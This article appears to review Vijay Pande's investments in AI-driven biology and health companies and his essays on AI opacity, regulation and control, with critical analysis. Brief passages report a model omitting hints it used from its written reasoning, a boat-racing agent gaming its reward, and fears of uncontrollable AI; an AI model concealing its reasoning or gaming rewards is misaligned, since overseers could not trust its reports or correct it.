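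Only about 7.9 per cent of ordinary drugs that enter trials reach the market. That figure is the product of four success rates from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group that tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. About 52 per cent of drugs got through Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. Of those, 29 per cent got through Phase II, usually the first real test of whether a drug works, and 58 per cent of the drugs that passed Phase II got through the larger Phase III trials. Regulators approved 91 per cent of the drugs that companies submitted.

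Machine learning seems to have helped most at the first of these stages. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase I, but only about 40 per cent of the few that had finished Phase II passed it. If the Phase I rate rose to 85 per cent and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would go from 7.9 to 12.9 per cent. That would be a big gain for an investor, but about seven in eight drugs would still fail. Better predictions of absorption and toxicity, the kind PotentialNet offers, don't show whether a drug acts on the right cause of a disease.

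Drug development costs have not fallen either. OpenAI estimates that they double roughly every nine years. At that rate, they rose about 2.3-fold between Pande's first fund and the end of 2026, while computing became about 45 times cheaper, assuming its cost halves every two years. a16z still estimates that a successful drug takes about $2 billion and 13 years to develop, in a newsletter covered by EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI cutting costs of drug development*. The firm expects AI to reduce both figures by raising success rates and shortening approval times. Patrick Hsu, who co-founded the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre that builds AI models of biology, is less hopeful about the timetable. Sequoia Capital's *Arc Institute’s Patrick Hsu on Building an App Store for Biology* summarises his view as "Drug discovery is not the bottleneck", because trials and testing hold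 drugs back.

a16z meanwhile grew more ambitious. Agarwala, Conde and colleagues (2020), in *Bio Fund III*, a post Pande co-wrote, declared that bio was "becoming everything", and in 2024 a16z (2024) presented a podcast with him on how computer science had "subsumed biotech". The rule against drug companies had gone by then. Lilly's fund was expressly for companies developing treatments, among others.

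### How the companies have done

Devoted Health, the largest of the successes, has little to do with engineering biology. It sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health insurance that the US government pays for on behalf of older people, and combines them with its own clinics and software. a16z led a $300 million investment in 2018. By January 2026 the company had 466,000 members in 29 states, up 121 per cent in a year, according to Devoted Health (2026). It had also just raised another $366 million.

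Fast growth doesn't prove that an insurer is pricing its plans well, and Devoted's quality scores are mixed. Devoted stresses in its announcement that all its members in rated plans are in ones with at least four stars out of five on measures such as breast cancer screening. But in Medicare's overall ratings, which appear in the small print at the end, 12 of the 22 contracts listed have fewer than the four stars needed for a Medicare quality bonus. The contracts differ in size, so this doesn't mean that most members are in the weaker ones.

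Omada Health fits the 2015 plan better. Pande named it as a pioneer of digital therapeutics, and it has sold its diabetes and weight programmes mainly through employers and insurers. It went public in June 2025, raising $150 million at $19 a share. In 2024 it lost $47 million on revenue of $170 million. Another company in the field, Pear Therapeutics, sold apps that doctors prescribed and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

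Pande had also predicted that within 10 to 20 years, treating everything with pills would look "backwards and even barbaric". Since then, GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity have become one of the biggest successes in the drug industry's history. Omada now sells coaching to people who take them, so its behavioural treatment partly supplements medication.

Apeel tested whether the thesis could work outside healthcare. Its edible coating, made from plant fats, slows the drying and spoiling of fruit. A food coating is easier to engineer than a drug because it doesn't have to go through three phases of clinical trials. a16z led a $33 million investment in 2016, and in 2021 investors valued the company at more than $2 billion. That valuation dates from the height of a boom in startup investment, so it is weak evidence of lasting success.

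insitro is a more direct test. Daphne Koller, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of Coursera, started it in 2018 to find drug targets by training networks on large sets of data from human cells and patients. The company has raised more than $600 million and attracted partnerships with Gilead and Bristol Myers Squibb. In May 2025 it cut 22 per cent of its staff, before any drug of its own had entered a clinical trial. Seven years is not unusually slow for a drug company, but speed was supposed to be part of the advantage.

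BioAge ran into the kind of risk Pande had wanted to avoid. The company searches data on how people age for proteins that might protect health, and it chose azelaprag, a drug from the biotechnology company Amgen, to act on one of them. BioAge raised nearly $200 million when it went public in September 2024. That December it stopped a Phase II obesity trial because 11 of the 204 people taking azelaprag had raised liver enzymes, a warning sign of liver damage, and its shares fell by more than 70 per cent in a day. The company dropped the drug the following month and moved on to one that reduces inflammation. Its analysis of human data had not protected it against a side effect of this particular molecule, and the trial ended too early to show whether BioAge had chosen the right target.

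### The cancer test forecast

In 2017 Pande predicted that blood tests for early cancer would be routine within ten years. That year a16z led a $65 million investment in Freenome, which uses machine learning to recognise patterns in the DNA fragments and other traces that tumours release into the blood. The company started with bowel cancer.

In Freenome's main trial, PREEMPT CRC, people of average risk took the test and also had a colonoscopy, so doctors could check each result. Shaukat and colleagues published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. Of 27,010 people in the analysis, 72 had bowel cancer, and the test found 57 of them, or 79 per cent. It found only 57 per cent of cancers at the earliest stage, which matter most to the forecast, and 12.5 per cent of advanced precancerous growths, which a doctor can remove before they turn into cancer. Cologuard Plus, a home stool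 test, found 43 per cent of such growths in its own trial.

False positives also matter when so few people have the disease. The test was wrongly positive for 8.5 per cent of the 24,371 people with neither cancer nor an advanced growth, or about 2,065 people. It also caught 57 cancers and 321 advanced growths, so 2,443 people tested positive in total, and about one in 43 of them had cancer. The test can still be worthwhile if those without cancer only need a colonoscopy they should have had anyway, and a blood test may reach people who refuse every other kind.

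By August 2025 Freenome had applied to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval. That month Exact Sciences, the maker of Cologuard, agreed to pay $75 million upfront and up to $700 million more later for the rights to sell Freenome's bowel cancer tests. In July 2024 the agency had approved a competing test, Guardant Health's Shield, as the first blood test for primary bowel cancer screening in average-risk adults.

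Pande was therefore right that such tests would reach patients within the decade, though a rival to his own company reached them first. His prediction that the tests would be "routine" is harder to accept. Shield covers one cancer and, like Freenome's test, misses most precancerous growths, so a blood test is a poor replacement for colonoscopy in people willing to have the procedure.

### VZVC

Pande and Zack Werner founded VZVC in San Francisco in October 2025. Superscout reports that VZVC is seeking up to $400 million for its first fund, but describes the figure as unconfirmed. At $400 million, the fund would be twice the size of the first fund Pande raised at a16z and slightly more than a quarter the size of the last.

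Pande says VZVC backs founders working on very large problems, especially in AI and the life sciences. According to Superscout, the firm mainly looks for companies using AI in healthcare that are at the seed and Series A stages, the first rounds of outside investment.

VZVC's first disclosed investment was in Devoted Health, a company more than eight years old. In January 2026 Devoted named VZVC among the new investors in its $366 million Series F round, which a16z, an existing investor, also joined. Pande knew the company well from his years at a16z, so it was a less speculative choice than a new AI startup would have been. Outsiders can learn little from the deal about how he and Werner pick companies at the stage where they are said to specialise.

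## Public statements on AI, 2018 to 2026

Pande has also written about AI for newspapers and magazines, usually as an optimist responding to people who are more worried than he is. The New York Times published his *Artificial Intelligence's "Black Box" Is Nothing to Fear* on 25 January 2018, and a16z reposted it in 2020 as *Why We Shouldn't Fear AI in Healthcare*.

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. A neural network fits this description because an engineer can read all its weights and still not know why it labelled one mole cancerous and another harmless. Pande was responding to critics such as New York University's AI Now Institute, which had recommended that public agencies in health care, criminal justice, welfare and education not use such systems.

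### The black box argument

His case has four steps, the second of them mostly implied.

1. A doctor cannot fully explain a diagnosis. She can name some of the evidence, but not every study, past case and hunch that shaped her judgement.
2. Patients trust doctors anyway, just as people rely on weather forecasts without fully understanding the weather.
3. Engineers can inspect an AI system in ways that nobody can inspect a brain.
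4. The opacity of AI is therefore no special reason to fear it.

Pande argued forcefully for the third step, calling AI "the more transparent of intelligences". He cited auditing models and finding gaps in what they know, but he also relied on two future developments, "debugging tools that will inevitably be built" and possible links between brains and computers. He said that AI still needed oversight, which he described as professionals managing "a team of AI workers", and did not mention regulators or trials.

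Pande was investing in medical AI companies when he wrote this. One of his examples was detecting very early cancer from blood, which is the business of Freenome. The essay does not mention Freenome, in which a16z had led an investment the year before. He had a financial interest in hospitals accepting systems they could not explain, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Psychologists have good evidence for the first step. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet none gave its position as a reason.

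The step from there to trusting AI is harder. In *Fear the Black Box*, a reply from the same year, Robin Berjon objected that a doctor's explanation is meant to be a series of meaningful steps that someone else can follow, check and correct, rather than a record of what happened in her brain.

A doctor might diagnose a heart attack from chest pain and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A colleague who knows that the patient has kidney disease, which can also raise troponin, can ask for a second sample to see whether the level is changing. The colleague can check the doctor's reason against the patient even if troponin wasn't what really persuaded the doctor. Berjon wrote that much of machine learning offered only the software equivalent of a list of firing neurons. If such a system produced a surprising diagnosis, doctors would struggle to tell whether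 it was a brilliant insight or a bug.

Berjon wanted a general rule against unexplained decisions, and pointed to the European Union's data protection law, which was about to give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much companies had to explain under that law. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about an automated credit check that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a formula is not enough.

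He allowed that some systems might be worth using unexplained. Medicine already has a way to deal with treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, the clinical trial, and Berjon thought algorithms that affect people's lives should go through trials as thorough as those for drugs. This seems to me

 the better answer to Pande, because it accepts most of the comparison with doctors and asks for safeguards to match.

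Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on the records of one hospital system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The program missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. A bad program can harm more patients than a bad doctor can, because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that installs it.

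### Whether medicine needs explanations

Researchers also disagree about this. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who builds networks that predict breast cancer from mammograms, calls the black box problem "a myth" in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. She argues that methods for interpreting networks already exist, and that doctors don't need to understand a tool to use it, since few of them understand how the MRI scanners they rely on work.

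The MRI comparison is limited because the designers of a neural network often can't predict when its output will be misleading. A radiologist may not know the physics of a scanner, but its designers do, and they can predict when an image will be misleading.

Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, doubts the existing methods of explaining a network's decisions. A common one is a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that the network seems to have relied on. According to Undark, Lipton thinks researchers often pick whichever picture matches what they hoped to see, "throwing spaghetti at the wall and calling it explanations". In the BMJ, a group of physicians and researchers argued for real explanations, asking why patients should trust a recommendation if their doctors don't know the reason for the diagnosis.

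An older case shows how a good explanation can help people catch a model's mistake. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could safely go home. One program learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were at lower risk, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed that rule would have sent home people who needed the most help. The researchers noticed the mistake because the program produced rules they could read. They had a more accurate neural network, but decided against using it on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

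Testing the network on more of the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the rule held in those records. A trial in which the program made the decisions might have exposed it, but by harming patients. So explanation and testing catch different mistakes, and Pande's comparison with doctors is no reason to give up either.

### Looking inside neural networks

Researchers did build the tools Pande expected. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an interpretability study, traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a medical case. A pregnant woman had high blood pressure, pain on the right side of her abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about, and it suggested disturbed vision. The researchers found that it had internally represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy,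 although the question did not mention the condition. When they suppressed that representation, the model suggested a different symptom. Nobody can remove one idea from a doctor's mind and rerun the consultation, so on this point Pande was right about the advantage machines have over brains. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even short prompts took hours of human work. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also reported in 2025 that a leading technique for splitting a network's activity into concepts was worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler one.

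Language models can also give reasons in words, as doctors do, which few medical networks could do in 2018. Those reasons may leave out what mattered, as the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings did. For Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answers to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. A doctor can still check the stated reasons against the patient, as Berjon wanted, but they are poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. Pande's prediction that tools would "inevitably" appear has held up, but his claim that AI was already the more transparent intelligence was premature.

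### Doctors as supervisors

Pande also forecast in 2018 that AI would replace doctors in making the primary diagnosis. Doctors would ensure that the diagnosis was relevant to the patient and decide when to explain more, much as airline pilots supervise an autopilot landing in bad weather.

A narrow version of this arrived within three months, when the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. The program checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading them. In a trial of 900 patients, it caught 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. The trial was close to the kind of testing Berjon had asked for.

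In most of medicine, AI has advised doctors instead of replacing their first judgement. At Massachusetts General Hospital, for example, Undark described a network that processed all 50,000 of the hospital's yearly screening mammograms and passed its findings to the radiologists. This is partly because medical societies insist that doctors have the final say. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, by Vinod Khosla and a co-author, disputes that position. Khosla, like Pande, is an investor with a stake in the outcome.

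It is also unclear how much a supervising doctor adds. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 evidently ignored or misused some of its good advice. This casts some doubt on a forecast in which the doctor's main job is to supervise, although written cases leave out examining a patient and deciding what to ask, so the trial isn't a fair comparison for a whole consultation.

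### The 2023 essays

A few months after ChatGPT's release, Pande (2023) wrote an essay for Time, *To Make a Real Difference in Health Care*, in which he was less impressed by the new chatbots than many investors were. GPT-4 had beaten the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam by 20 points, but he thought such models were "good at everything—but great at nothing". He argued that medicine needed specialist AIs that learned as doctors do.

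Pande proposed building AI in layers, much as medical students study biology and chemistry first, then disease, and then spend years watching experts at work. One model would learn biology and another chemistry, each forming a simplified internal map of its subject. Developers would then add data on health care or drug design. Leading doctors would wear recording devices so that the systems could learn the parts of the job that textbooks don't cover.

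General models soon did better than this suggested, at least on exams. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, answered 90.2 per cent of a set of licensing-style questions correctly. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted for medicine, had scored 86.5 per cent. But exams mostly test what is in textbooks, and Pande's argument was about other kinds of knowledge. AlphaFold, the great success of AI in biology at the time, was a specialized model.

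Pande wanted many specialist AIs, so that one could give a second opinion on another. If three systems each get one diagnosis in ten wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three learned from the same flawed records and make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, which is no better than using one system. Pande seems to have recognised this, since he asked for systems that differ in their code, data and testing.

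In the essay, Pande repeated the black box claim more cautiously, calling human decisions "arguably more opaque". He again pointed out that people can take an AI apart and study the pieces. This time he wanted them to do so mainly to learn from it, so that specialist AIs could eventually teach human specialists.

The following month, Pande (2023) addressed wider fears about AI in a Fortune article, *A.I. fear-mongering won’t make the world a better place*. He asked whether machines might escape human control or people might use them to start wars, and answered "Certainly not" for existing technology and anything that could be built in the foreseeable future. He thought the more pessimistic fears were new versions of old problems, such as scams, which had moved from the doorstep to the post and then to email.

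He weighed these against a large benefit, that AI could give everyone services now largely reserved for the rich, including medicine, law and education. He also discussed prevention and access to care in his interview with the medical journal NEJM AI.

Pande accepted that AI needed "guardrails" but opposed bringing down "the regulatory hammer" in America. He did not name any rule he would support. He wrote that necessary regulations would follow in time, as seat belts had followed cars.

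The history of seat belts is less reassuring than he made it sound. The United States first required them in new cars for the 1968 model year, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T, and by then road accidents were killing more than 50,000 Americans a year. His comparison also depends on people being able to correct a technology after it has gone wrong. That is reasonable for scams and most medical errors, but people who fear losing control of AI doubt that they could correct it afterward, and in the essay he offers them little argument beyond a lack of present evidence.

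### Unintended goals

In an a16z podcast listed on Podbean, Pande and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, discussed people who believe AI is dangerous. Ng had publicly invited such people to talk to him.

In the 2018 essay and the two from 2023, Pande discusses opacity and bias and, more briefly, misuse and loss of control. None of the three discusses a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend, although the problem was already familiar. In 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

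Such a failure doesn't require bad intentions, or even a machine that is hard to understand. The boat's behaviour was visible on the screen. A medical system could fail in the same way if its developers rewarded it for something easier to measure than health, such as fewer return visits. It might then discourage sick people from coming back. Pande's answer to opacity would help only if the inspection tools could show what a system was aiming at before it did harm.

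### The Renaissance Papers

Pande published a dozen essays in *The Renaissance Papers* on Substack between 1 September and 6 November 2026. He describes their shared premise as the idea that AI is making intelligence abundant, but capability "does not tell us what is worth doing with it". He asks what kinds of institutions, economy and people could turn the change into a golden age instead of a decline.

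Pande's September essays start with incentives. *Why Do the Worst People Keep Winning?* concerns ruthless people who learn to talk in terms of duty, and *We Don't Need Better People* attributes the different fates of Florence and Rome to what each society rewarded with status. Pande's remedy is a "better game", in which cooperation is the rational strategy. He followed it with an essay on where that approach does and doesn't work.

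In October he turned to character. *How to Engineer a Soul* applies the engineering language of his biotech years to story, ritual, confession and a purpose larger than oneself. *What It Takes to Create People We Can Trust With Power*, published on 13 October, discusses what the ideal person should be like. This is slightly at odds with the September title about not needing better people. Perhaps he thinks good institutions reduce the need for virtue but still depend on some trustworthy people to run them.

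His essay on children, *AI Will Make Your Kids Powerful. But Who Will They Become?*, shows the clearest change in tone. In 2023 he described education as one of the services that AI would open to everyone. By 30 September 2026 he was telling parents that their child "is being raised by machines nobody answers for", including an AI tutor and a chatbot that answers at midnight. He was complaining about a lack of accountability, which he had written little about in the Fortune essay.

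Even so, Pande seems to be asking a new question in the series more than reversing his position. He still expects AI to give people great power and still thinks they can choose the outcome, since his stated aim is to "build the next Renaissance on purpose". He now emphasises the dangers of bad incentives, weak character and institutions that fail to hold anyone responsible.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has a similar worry about institutions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, written in January 2026, he calls it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. Others at AI companies are at least as worried about the AI systems themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the alignment of AI systems' goals and values. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay* that the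 Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was leaving the industry that same week because he feared companies were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control. Coxon thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. That is one researcher's guess, but when Pande ruled out such a loss of control for the foreseeable future in 2023, most people would have considered 2027 well within that period.
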